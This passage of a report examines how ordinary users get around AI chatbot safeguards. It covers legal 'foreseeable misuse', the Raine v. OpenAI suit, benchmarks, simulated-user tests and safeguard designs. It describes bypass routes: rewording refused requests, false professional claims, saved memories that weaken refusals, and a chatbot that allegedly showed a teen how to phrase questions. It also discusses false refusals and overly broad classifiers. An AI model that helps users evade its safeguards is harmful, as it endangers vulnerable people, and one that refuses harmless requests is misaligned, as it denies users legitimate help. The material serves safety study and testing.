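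The table also shows that the matrix leaves out how much harm a bypass could do. The database and the one-line fix get identical scores, although a mistake in the database could make a company lose its customer records. An earlier amendment to the standard, ISO (2007), bases the extent of the countermeasures on both how likely an attempt is and the risk if it succeeds. The matrix helps estimate the chance of bypass in the expected-harm sum, but the assessor still has to estimate the harm separately.

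Chatbots pose a harder problem because nobody can list everything people do with them. Covering companion users would also require a column for preserving a character, which has no counterpart in a factory. Audrey would score zero in every column because she never noticed the refusal she weakened.

### Foreseeable misuse in European law

Machinery law makes manufacturers partly responsible for predictable bypassing of safeguards. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, explains that defeating a guard because it impairs the work is foreseeable misuse, which the manufacturer should already have considered. The company operating the machine is primarily responsible, but the manufacturer can also be liable for an unsuitable safety concept, especially if it didn't take enough account of misuse it could have foreseen.

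The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses the same concept. Article 3 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of an AI system outside its intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The definition doesn't depend on whether the person meant well, so it could include both a fraudster's predictable trick and an employee who clicks through every warning.

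Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must estimate the risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It should then remove or reduce those risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control what remains, and give the organisations using the system the information they need. This order is familiar from machine design. Article 14 applies the same standard to human oversight, so a provider can't assume that the person supervising a system will read every alert.

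The duty applies only to high-risk systems, which include those used to select job applicants, grade students or assess credit, along with AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. An employer's hiring tool is therefore high-risk even if it runs on the same model as a general chatbot or coding agent, which isn't high-risk just because people use it a lot.

Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's member states and Parliament provisionally agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 9 therefore sets out what EU lawmakers expect of companies, but there is not yet a body of decisions about which workarounds a provider should have foreseen.

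Some workarounds may not be misuse. A person who imports memories through a company's own import page, or presses "yes, and don't ask again", is using the product as intended. If harm follows, the company can hardly call the behaviour unexpected. Using bypass mode on an ordinary work computer better fits the legal definition of foreseeable misuse, because Anthropic's documentation limits that mode to isolated environments and many programmers will predictably use it elsewhere.

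### *Raine v. OpenAI*

An American court may have to decide whether a user's way around a chatbot's safeguards was foreseeable. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death (Raine and Raine, 2025, *Complaint*).

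The case doesn't fit neatly among benign workarounds, because Adam was at risk of harming himself. But he wasn't an attacker either, since he was one of the people the safeguard was meant to protect. A threat model that includes only people who wish to harm others would miss cases as serious as his.

The family argues that OpenAI could have built the product differently. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family says in its suit that the company already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

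In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also cited his statements to the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. In the same filing, OpenAI argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which forbid users to get around its protective measures. It attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse of the product, including "unforeseeable use".

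The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act. The family also alleges that the chatbot had suggested how Adam could present his questions so that it would answer them. If that is right, it is hard to call the workaround unforeseeable, because the product helped him find it.

Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence to a product-liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it was therefore the sole cause of the harm. Less extraordinary misuse may still reduce the damages a defendant has to pay. A term of use that forbids a workaround is therefore of limited help to OpenAI in arguing that the misuse was unforeseeable, and may even suggest that the company expected people to try it.

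The 100 referrals to help can support either side. They are evidence that the safeguard often worked, but they also mean that signs of danger appeared repeatedly in one teenager's conversations, so it is reasonable to ask why the conversations continued. On the day the family sued, four months after Adam's death, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. This acknowledgment doesn't establish what the company knew while he was using the product.

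Causation is a separate question. A jury could find that OpenAI should have foreseen the workaround and still decide that ChatGPT didn't cause the death. It could also find that a chatbot contributed to the death of someone who was already at serious risk.

The courts have settled little of this so far. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among them. Coordination lets one court manage similar lawsuits together, but it does not determine fault. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reported that the families did not yet know whether the company could be held legally responsible.

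In an earlier case over a different chatbot, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida ruled in May 2025 that claims of defective design and failure to warn could go forward against Character.AI's maker. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* explains that the court left open whether the chatbot was a "product", and that the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

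### Tesla's attention checks

US car regulators have dealt with a similar argument for longer. Tesla's Autopilot can steer a car within its lane, but the driver has to keep watching the road. For years, the main check on this was a sensor that detected a light pull on the steering wheel. Some drivers hung a weight on the wheel to imitate a hand, much as the hospital clinicians covered their proximity sensors with styrofoam cups.

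The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, first acted against a company that sold such a weight, the "Autopilot Buddy". In June 2018, it ordered the company to stop marketing it to American drivers. The agency thus treated the bypass as the fault of someone other than the carmaker, and its order did nothing about drivers who made their own weights or looked away.

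NHTSA later conducted a long investigation into the car's design. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla didn't accept the agency's analysis but agreed to add more alerts through a software update. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot's weak attention checks didn't suit such a permissive system.

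Those crash figures concern inattentive driving in general, not specifically people who put weights on the wheel. Tesla had told drivers to stay alert and keep their hands on the wheel, just as OpenAI tells users not to bypass its protections. NHTSA still considered what many ordinary drivers would predictably do with the car Tesla had built.

That is easier for a regulator than for the court in *Raine*. NHTSA reviewed hundreds of crashes and could press for a change to every affected car without proving that the design caused any particular death. The Raines have to connect a design to one person's death, from a record made up largely of his private conversations.

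A recall doesn't guarantee a good remedy, either. NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation and on the same day opened another into whether Tesla's update had worked, partly because crashes had continued. It also noted that part of the fix required owners to opt in and let drivers easily reverse it.

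## Testing safeguards against ordinary behaviour

NHTSA judged Tesla's car by what drivers did with it. To judge its own product this way, an AI company needs tests in which people behave much as they normally would. Standard red-teaming measures whether a skilled person or a program can force a safeguard to fail. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched a public ranking of models' security and reported a hundredfold gap between the safeguards of leading models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). That gap matters to anyone worried about attackers, but it doesn't show which model is safer for someone who has talked to it every evening for months.

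The test requests are part of the problem. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that common safety test sets use so many openly alarming words that low attack success rates make models look safer than they are. A person with a risky question about their own medicines is unlikely to use such words. Near-copies of other requests also make up more than 45% of AdvBench, the set used to test Audrey's chatbot.

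A test that sends each request once from an empty account also can't detect how failures add up or cluster over repeated use. Suppose a safeguard fails 1% of the time, and a regular user makes 36 requests that should trigger it over six months. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^36, or about 30%. If saved memories double the failure rate to 2%, the chance is about 52%. In practice the failures would probably cluster, because a memory that weakens one reply is likely to weaken the next reply on the same subject. Failures would then affect fewer users, but affect each of them repeatedly.

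### Microsoft's red team and benign users

Red-teaming can cover ordinary users as well as attackers. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) set out the threat model that Microsoft's AI red team uses. It describes each failure by the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact, and the actor can be a scammer or a typical chatbot user. They think it is "probably worse" for a user to get harmful content by accident than for an attacker to get the same content on purpose, and they add that most safety research overlooks the accidental case.

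In one operation, the team posed as distressed users in conversations, such as someone who had lost a loved one or who expressed an intention to self-harm. In another, it asked an image generator for pictures of people such as secretaries and bosses without giving their gender, sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. In the second case, the product fails during normal use, without the user getting around any safeguard.

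Bullwinkel and colleagues give no failure rate for either case, so their work is better evidence that such tests are possible than of what the tests would find. Their standard form also fits these users awkwardly. For the distressed user, it lists "defense evasion" as a tactic, a term from a catalogue of attacks, although the testers were imitating someone who wanted comfort.

Another option is public red-teaming, which *Reality Check* (2025) recommends because people without security expertise may reveal uses that experts wouldn't anticipate. But participants still know that they are there to find failures.

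### Benchmarks for different types of user

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, originally planned to include ordinary users in its safety benchmark. For a trial version, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, defined three kinds of adult:

- **Typical users** don't try to provoke an unsafe answer, but may ask about something that happens to produce one.
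- **Malicious users** want to harm others and ask basic questions without using any tricks.
- **Vulnerable users** are at risk of suicide or self-harm and also ask plainly.

The trial version had 43,090 prompts. The prompts for typical users were all harmless, so the team could have used them to measure false refusals, but it lacked the resources to judge the answers for this.

The full version, AILuminate, no longer includes the typical user. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, written as if by "naive" and "knowledgeable" users. Both types are malicious or vulnerable, but the knowledgeable ones also know to add misleading context, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

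MLCommons still lists its safety benchmark as version 1.0. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply, and the benchmark excludes hazards that appear only after repeated interaction. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the consortium has since added a draft jailbreak benchmark and is working on tests for agents, and 109 models have been benchmarked.

MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* explains that the AILuminate benchmark primarily measures answers to malicious or vulnerable users, so its results are not a measure of everyday safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that several leading models earned "Very Good" or "Good" ratings under "standard use", and that all the models tested did worse against jailbreak attempts. Here, "standard use" mostly means a hazardous request without a jailbreak added.

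The grades are also mostly relative. A "Good" model gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as a reference system, so readers can't tell its failure rate from the grade alone. Only the top grade has a fixed limit, which is that under 0.1% of answers are unacceptable.

AILuminate tests models without saved memories, so it can miss failures that those memories cause. For medical, legal and financial questions, it accepts either a refusal or an answer with a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is correct. An imported memory such as "prefers answers without safety disclaimers" could turn a whole category of passing answers into failures for one user, without changing the model's public grade. MLCommons could check for this by sending the same prompts with and without saved memories, as PS-Bench did with harmful requests.

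### Simulated users with histories and goals

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person and talks to the chatbot being tested. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) created 30 simulated users by combining five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or permission for something risky. Each user talked three times with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations. Another model then scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

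Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, while Grok 4 did worst. Scores rose as conversations went on, which a test of single replies would have missed. The rise was steepest for users with mania or psychosis, and scores were lower for psychologically healthy users with the same six aims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also simulated the users, so the team retested it with GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge. Claude's score rose to 1.9, still well below GPT-5's.

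Weilnhammer and colleagues gave the simulated users ordinary problems, but told the simulator to plan messages likely to produce a safety failure and to stop once it had one or after ten rounds. Some of the rise in risk may therefore come from the simulator's repeated attempts to cause a failure. The study is good evidence that a vulnerable person could get a harmful reply within ten messages, but not of how many would.

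Other projects have made simulated users more realistic in ways that would help test workarounds:

- *Lost in Delusion* (2026) drew on 40 published sources about real people whose delusions had developed or deepened during long chatbot conversations, and used them to write 30 personas.
- *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) gave each account a short history of getting-to-know-you conversation before testing it, because companion apps often treat new accounts differently.
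- *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) paired highly and moderately vulnerable personas with low-vulnerability controls, and presented the chatbots as products, such as a companion called "Sister Lucy" for adolescents.

### People with an ordinary task

Researchers can also give people a task without mentioning attacks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, asked 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. An AI agent had to help them while following the company's policies, so refusing was sometimes correct. The same design could show how often people reword a request after a justified refusal, though the researchers didn't set out to measure workarounds.

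One study tested whether simulated users behave like people, scoring 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on traits such as tone, handling of information and reactions to mistakes. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Simulators tended to give all the details at once and showed little realistic frustration. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, while people pushed back. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users.

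Simulated users make workarounds look too rare if they accept refusals politely, and too common if they are told to find failures. Nobody knows the size of either error, so averaging the two results wouldn't correct them. Better instructions help somewhat. *VERA-MH* (2026), a mental health test, found that its early simulated users wrote tidy paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. It told later versions to match their character's way of writing and to leave when the chatbot was no longer useful, and many then quit in apparent frustration. *ChatChecker* (2025) includes deliberately difficult simulated users who contradict themselves or keep changing their goals. *MatrAIx* (2026) proposes simulation on a far larger scale, but calls for stronger checks against long-term human data before anyone uses simulated behaviour to assess safety.

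Studies with real people have a different problem, because the participants know they are in a study. Somebody playing a customer loses nothing if the agent refuses to change an invented booking, and may give up sooner than a person who needs to get home. Being watched could also make people more careful, or less willing to ask embarrassing questions. Hiding the exact purpose helps a little. Anthropic's 1,053 testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and the novices in the biology study were busy with difficult problems, but neither group was doing its own work. A study that let people use the product for their own purposes over several weeks would be slower, but closer to ordinary use.

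### Real conversations and settings

Usage logs avoid much of this, because most of the people in them aren't taking part in an experiment. OpenAI describes one way to use them before a model's release in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

1. The company takes recent conversations with an older model and removes identifying details.
2. It cuts each conversation just before one of the old model's replies.
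3. The new model writes a reply in its place.
4. The company looks for bad replies and uses their frequency to predict how often they will occur after release.
5. After the release, it checks the prediction against real use.

In a study of GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at the kinds of bad behaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. This is useful for spotting a model that is getting worse, but predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting the rate itself.

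The main weakness of replay for studying workarounds is that the new model writes only one reply, and the user's next recorded message is a response to the old model. If the new model refuses more often, researchers can count the extra refusals but can't tell whether users would accept them, reword the request or leave.

Settings logs are simpler and record workarounds that users leave on, which a conversation may not show. Without reading any code, Anthropic could count the Claude Code sessions that began with checks bypassed, although the setting doesn't show which sessions ran in isolated environments.

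Privacy limits who can do this work. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations, and has tried WildChat, a public collection of chats, as a substitute. Saved memory makes the problem worse, because a list of someone's job, illness and home town may identify them even without a name. As a compromise, outsiders could write the test and the company could run it and publish the counts, but outsiders would then have to trust the company to run it properly.

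Withholding all test records isn't a good solution either. For *Safety Silencing in Public LLMs*, a small independent report, testers held long, emotional conversations without using known jailbreaks. They concluded that a friendly persona can weaken safeguards without the user noticing. This is consistent with some of the memory experiments, but the testers published no transcripts or counts, partly for privacy, so nobody can check how often the safeguards weakened.

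### Four measures

An attack success rate doesn't measure how users respond to a safeguard, so four other figures would help. Here, encounters with a safeguard include false refusals as well as the occasions when it should act.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| **Workaround rate** | Encounters that end in a bypass ÷ all encounters |
| **False refusal rate** | Acceptable requests refused ÷ acceptable requests sent |
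| **Permanently-off share** | Users who have had the safeguard off for at least 30 days ÷ all active users |
| **Departure share** | Users who move to another product within 30 days of an encounter ÷ all users who had an encounter |

The share of users who leave after encountering a safeguard is the hardest to measure, because a company can see that someone has stopped using its product but not where they went. The company would need to survey former users and compare them with people who did not encounter a safeguard, since some customers leave for other reasons, such as price.

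This invented log shows how to calculate a workaround rate:

| User | What happened | Should the safeguard have acted? | Bypass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Refused, gave up | Yes | No |
| **Ana** | Refused, mentioned a nursing course, got an answer | No | Yes |
| **Ben** | Refused, reworded twice, got an answer | Yes | Yes |
| **Ben** | Refused, asked for a general explanation instead | Yes | No |
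| **Chloe** | Got an answer at once, with saved memories in the input | Yes | Yes |
| **Chloe** | Got another answer the same way | Yes | Yes |
| **Dev** | Refused, closed the app | No | No |
| **Dev** | Refused, gave up | No | No |

Four of the eight encounters ended in a bypass, so the workaround rate is 50%. An analyst who searched only for refusals would miss Chloe and count two bypasses in six encounters, or 33%. Of the five encounters where the safeguard should have acted, three ended in a bypass, or 60%. This last rate is the most relevant to safety because it excludes Ana, whose nursing course only corrected a false refusal. A company should publish it alongside the overall rate.

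The log contains three false refusals but can't provide a false refusal rate, because it leaves out all the acceptable requests that the chatbot answered normally.

It also doesn't establish whether Ben meant harm. Under AILuminate's instructions, human reviewers assume benign intent when a case is truly ambiguous. This is sensible for scoring answers, but it would bias a study of who gets around safeguards. Reviewers could use a third label, "unclear", and report a range. If they judged 600 of 1,000 bypasses benign, 50 malicious and 350 unclear, the benign share would be between 60% and 95%. Asking users the same day why they did it might narrow the range, although people with bad intentions would have reason to lie.

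### A test plan for saved memory

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot's saved memory gradually removes warnings and refusals that a stranger would get. A test could look like this:

| Part of the test | Plan |
|---|---|
| **People** | 300 adult volunteers who use the chatbot for their own purposes with memory on |
| **Simulated users** | 40 with serious vulnerabilities and 20 low-risk controls |
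| **Length** | 12 weeks, with tests at the start, after 4 weeks and at the end |
| **Questions** | 20 that need a warning, 10 that the chatbot should refuse and 20 that sound alarming but are acceptable |
| **Conditions** | The user's own memories, no memories, or a simulated stranger's memories of similar length |
| **Main outcome** | Share of the 20 warning questions answered without the necessary warning |
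| **Failure** | The results can't rule out an increase of more than 2 percentage points over the condition with no memories |

With each volunteer's permission, the researchers would send the questions to a temporary copy of the volunteer's account. Volunteers would then never see a dangerous answer, and they couldn't affect the test by being more careful than usual. The copies would have to run inside the real product, with its filters and safety routing. Reviewers, including a pharmacist for the medical questions, would score the answers without knowing which condition had produced them.

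Testing with the stranger's memories shows whether any extra text makes answers lose their warnings. If only the user's own memories do this, the content of those memories is responsible. The tests after 4 and 12 weeks show whether the effect grows as memories build up.

With 300 volunteers and 20 warning questions, each test produces 6,000 pairs of answers, one with memory and one without. One person's answers will resemble one another, so the estimate might only be accurate to about one percentage point either way. If 5% of answers lack a necessary warning without memory and 6.5% lack one with it, the likely increase is between 0.5 and 2.5 points. The feature fails because the increase could exceed 2 points. This rule puts the burden of proof on the company, which would otherwise benefit from running a small, imprecise test. The 2-point limit is a judgement, and the company should set it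 before seeing any results.

The feature could be safe on average but dangerous for some volunteers, so the researchers should also ask each of the ten questions that call for a refusal five times with each volunteer's memories and five times without them. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer at least twice with the memories and never without them, the researchers should repeat the question 50 more times in both conditions, because a few of the 3,000 combinations of volunteer and question will show this difference by chance. If the difference persists for even one volunteer, the feature fails regardless of the average.

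The acceptable questions measure how memory affects false refusals. Fewer false refusals would be a benefit, but the company should report it separately and not use it to offset missing warnings. To find out whether memory also changes what people do, such as how often they reword requests or leave, the company would need another 300 volunteers, chosen at random to have memory switched off.

The simulated users cover situations that researchers shouldn't provoke in a volunteer, such as a suicidal crisis. They would have 12 weeks' worth of conversations, could quit, and wouldn't be told to look for failures. Before relying on them, the researchers should check that the low-risk ones write and respond to refusals like the volunteers do.

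The test relies on volunteers, and people who let researchers copy their saved memories probably have less sensitive memories than people who decline. The test could therefore miss the users whose memories most weaken the chatbot's safeguards.

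## Designing safeguards that people have less reason to avoid

When a test shows that ordinary users often get around a safeguard, the company can make the safeguard harder to avoid or give people less reason to try. Machine designers who score the incentive to bypass a guard start by identifying why people would bypass it. With a chatbot, the reason is often that it refused a harmless request.

### Partial answers

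The simplest way to reduce false refusals is to loosen the safeguard, but this usually lets more harmful requests through. OpenAI tried to avoid that trade-off when it trained GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which focuses on whether the answer is dangerous rather than on what the request suggests about the user. A safe completion gives as much help as the company's rules allow.

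In one example, OpenAI's older model o3 fully answered a technical question about the electrical equipment for lighting a firework material from a distance, but refused a blunter version that asked for the same information. A user could therefore get the full answer by rewording the question. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when asked the technical version. It referred the user to safety standards and offered to draft a list of specifications to request from the manufacturer.

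The method has roughly three steps:

1. OpenAI writes rules about unsafe answers. For crime, the rules ask whether an answer would make harm materially easier, so a broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable.
2. The model learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without usable detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives.
3. The model practises on more requests. Grading models score each reply from 0 to 1 for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), and the reward is r = h × s.

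In a made-up example, dangerous instructions might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 would earn 0.1, and a useful general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 would earn 0.6. But an answer that broke the rules slightly, with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8, could earn more than any of these, at 0.72. The formula therefore strongly discourages serious violations but can still favour mild ones.

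Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained on safe completions gave fewer unsafe answers than the other model to ambiguous requests, and about as many to clearly harmless or malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about crime, though the extra failures were probably minor. In a separate test on biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

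People also judged pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's rules:

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Test model, refusal training** | 87% | 30% |
| **Test model, safe completions** | 90% | 53% |
| **o3** | 85% | 32% |
| **GPT-5** | 90% | 56% |

These ratings are better evidence of helpfulness than OpenAI's automated scores, which gave a flat refusal the lowest mark by definition. The two test models also make a cleaner comparison than o3 and GPT-5, which differ in many other ways.

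Partial answers are a promising way to give people less reason to reword their requests. The closest evidence comes from *Let Them Down Easy!*, in which 480 participants judged replies to requests with various motives. Replies that gave general information without usable details cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals, and the user's motive made almost no difference. The study did not measure whether people stop rewording their requests after a partial answer.

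Partial answers can also be dangerous. In tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, GPT-5 produced harmful content in 63 of 120 responses to requests about subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, according to the technology news site Futurism. GPT-5 answered some requests that GPT-4o had refused, including one for a fictional suicide note.

Yuan and colleagues' findings don't directly contradict OpenAI's, because their prompts covered crime, sexual content, hate and private information. A general overview may be safe for a question about car theft, but not for a reader at risk of self-harm. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 with help from more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies to people in distress, by the company's own standard.

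When even a general answer would be too risky, a company can still improve the refusal. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 70% of models' refusals gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason. The refusals typically criticised the request, and few were softened with an apology or a hedge. A novelist or nurse may reasonably resent that criticism. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to adjust a model's internal state so that it still refuses but adds an explanation and safe alternatives.

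Partial answers also make false refusals harder to measure. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test for models that read images, includes harmless tasks that involve harmful pictures, such as copying out the text in one. It counts safe completions separately from full answers and refusals. A test with only two categories would have to count these cautious replies as either successes or false refusals.

### Notices when another model takes over

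Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some risky requests to a less capable model. When Anthropic released it in June 2026, separate classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the requests they caught, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said they acted in under 5% of sessions on average, but a biologist could still encounter them every day.

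The notice lets users see that a safeguard has acted and decide whether the weaker model's answer is good enough, which ChatGPT's unannounced safety routing did not. The apps also label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation.

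The replacement answer probably leaves many people with no reason to look for a workaround. Older Claude models refused almost none of the medical exam questions that Okonkwo and colleagues asked, and a student who gets a correct answer from one of these models has little reason to keep rewording the question.

Anthropic even suggests rewording in some cases. According to its help page, a blocked request can trigger the safeguard again if it remains in the conversation, and editing the message often helps. This is sensible advice after a false alarm, and because users may be following it, a log of edited messages would be poor evidence of bad intent.

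The arrangement is less generous to developers who pay per use. Anthropic charges them for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including requests about biology, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It says false alarms are rarest in the categories where it charges, but an honest researcher whose request is wrongly blocked in one of those categories still has to pay.

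### Verified access for professionals

A politer refusal won't satisfy a professional who regularly needs restricted answers. Anthropic therefore offers the same underlying model as both Fable 5, which has the full set of safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has some of them lifted for approved users. At launch, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and run important infrastructure. It also planned to let a small number of life scientists use the model without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

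That separation limits the damage if Anthropic approves the wrong person, since a biologist's account doesn't include help with hacking. The company kept two versions in September, opening Fable 5.1 to everyone and limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

The approved route matters more when the ordinary safeguard is broad. Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, called Fable 5's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic said it was working to reduce false alarms in biology and pointed approved researchers to Mythos 5.

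*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a more general system. A classifier would sort the model's answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and a second check would compare the category with the user's verified credentials. Everyday answers would need no verification, but for a high-risk answer the user would need an email address from a recognised institution and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it. The company would publish these requirements so that people could get verified in advance.

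A verified credential is harder to fake than a sentence in a chat, so it should keep its value after word spreads. In the earlier example, 90 of every 100 people who asked about a dangerous dose were honest, and merely claiming to work in health care soon became worthless. Suppose that 30% of the honest people can get a credential, but only 1% of the dishonest ones can. These figures are also invented:

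| | Honest | Dishonest | Odds that a person is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With a credential** | 27 | 0.1 | 270 to 1 |
| **Without one** | 63 | 9.9 | About 6 to 1 |

The credential works very well for the 27 people who have it. The other 63 honest people now look slightly more suspicious than before, when the odds that a user was honest were 9 to 1. They could include students, retired nurses, novelists, independent security researchers, and scientists at institutions the company doesn't recognise. If the company tightens the ordinary safeguard because professionals have another route, honest people without the credential will have more reason to look for a workaround.

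An attacker could steal an approved account, bribe someone who has one or set up a convincing company. Well-meaning colleagues who share their accounts are probably a more common problem. Hospital and bank staff shared logins because people who needed access didn't have it, and a laboratory might do the same when a new student is waiting for approval. Approving new staff quickly would remove much of the reason to share. Wybitul acknowledges that verification also reduces users' privacy, gives some people better access than others and creates friction when the classifier makes a mistake. The proposal has not been tested in a trial.

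### ChatGPT's abandoned adult mode

Age checks are a simpler form of verified access. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would allow mature content for verified adults. By March 2026, it had abandoned this "adult mode". Lee and colleagues write that commentators partly attributed the decision to worries about AI companionship, including emotional over-attachment and the power companies gain over people's intimate lives.

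An adult mode could have given many role-players an approved way to get what they wanted. An adult who can write a sex scene openly doesn't need to look for wording that gets past a filter, and a company could then apply a stricter filter to everyone else. But some adults lack suitable identification or don't want it linked to their sexual interests, and teenagers could borrow a parent's verified account.

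The larger difficulty is that age is a poor measure of vulnerability. Age verification might keep a 15-year-old out of a sexual story, but it wouldn't show whether a 40-year-old was becoming dependent on an AI companion. OpenAI would have needed a separate safeguard against dependence, which some of the verified adults would have wanted to get around.

### Safeguards that hold despite saved memories

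An approved route would not help Audrey, the simulated user whose memories about hiking weakened a chatbot's refusals. The company has to make the safeguard work regardless of what her memories contain.

Guo and colleagues tried a fix that leaves the memories in place. Before the model uses them, the system looks for memories that might make the current request seem legitimate. It then adds a short reminder not to use personal information to justify or soften a risky request. They tested this on GPT-4o-mini, which had an attack success rate of 23.13% without memory:

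| Memory system | Attack success rate before | After | Score on questions about past conversations, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MemOS** | 28.73% | 19.63% | 44.18 and 44.94 |
| **MemU** | 28.46% | 19.40% | 34.71 and 34.05 |
| **A-Mem** | 29.66% | 24.14% | 29.95 and 24.38 |

With MemOS and MemU, the reminder barely reduced the model's ability to use what it knew about the user, but with A-Mem the reduction was noticeable. Guo and colleagues suggest this may be because the systems store memories differently.

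With MemOS and MemU, the rate fell below the model's 23.13% without memories. The reminder must therefore have done more than cancel the effect of the memories, perhaps by making the model more cautious in general. Researchers could test this by adding a similar reminder to requests without memories. They should also count false refusals, because asking the model about past conversations wouldn't show whether it had started refusing harmless requests, such as campers' questions about campfires.

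Another approach changes how the product presents memories to the model. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual single list of memories with groups for subjects such as health, work and finance. The best version let the sorting program create new groups when needed. Across seven models on PersistBench, it reduced the rate at which memories intruded into unrelated answers by an average of 8.8 percentage points. DeepSeek V3.2's rate fell from 69% to 55%.

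The models also became slightly better at using relevant memories, so this improvement had little apparent downside. By contrast, showing the model only the memories that closely resembled the question cut the average intrusion rate from 56.2% to 24.4% but raised the failure rate for useful memories from 23.3% to 71.3%. A chatbot that filters out most memories might fail to account for a user's allergy when it is relevant.

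Sorting memories by subject is unlikely to fix the weakened refusals, though Hannoon and colleagues did not test this. In PS-Bench, the most harmful memories were about the same subject as the request, so putting Audrey's camping trips under "outdoor activities" could make them even easier to connect with a question about fires. Sorting also left flattery almost unchanged, at around 95%.

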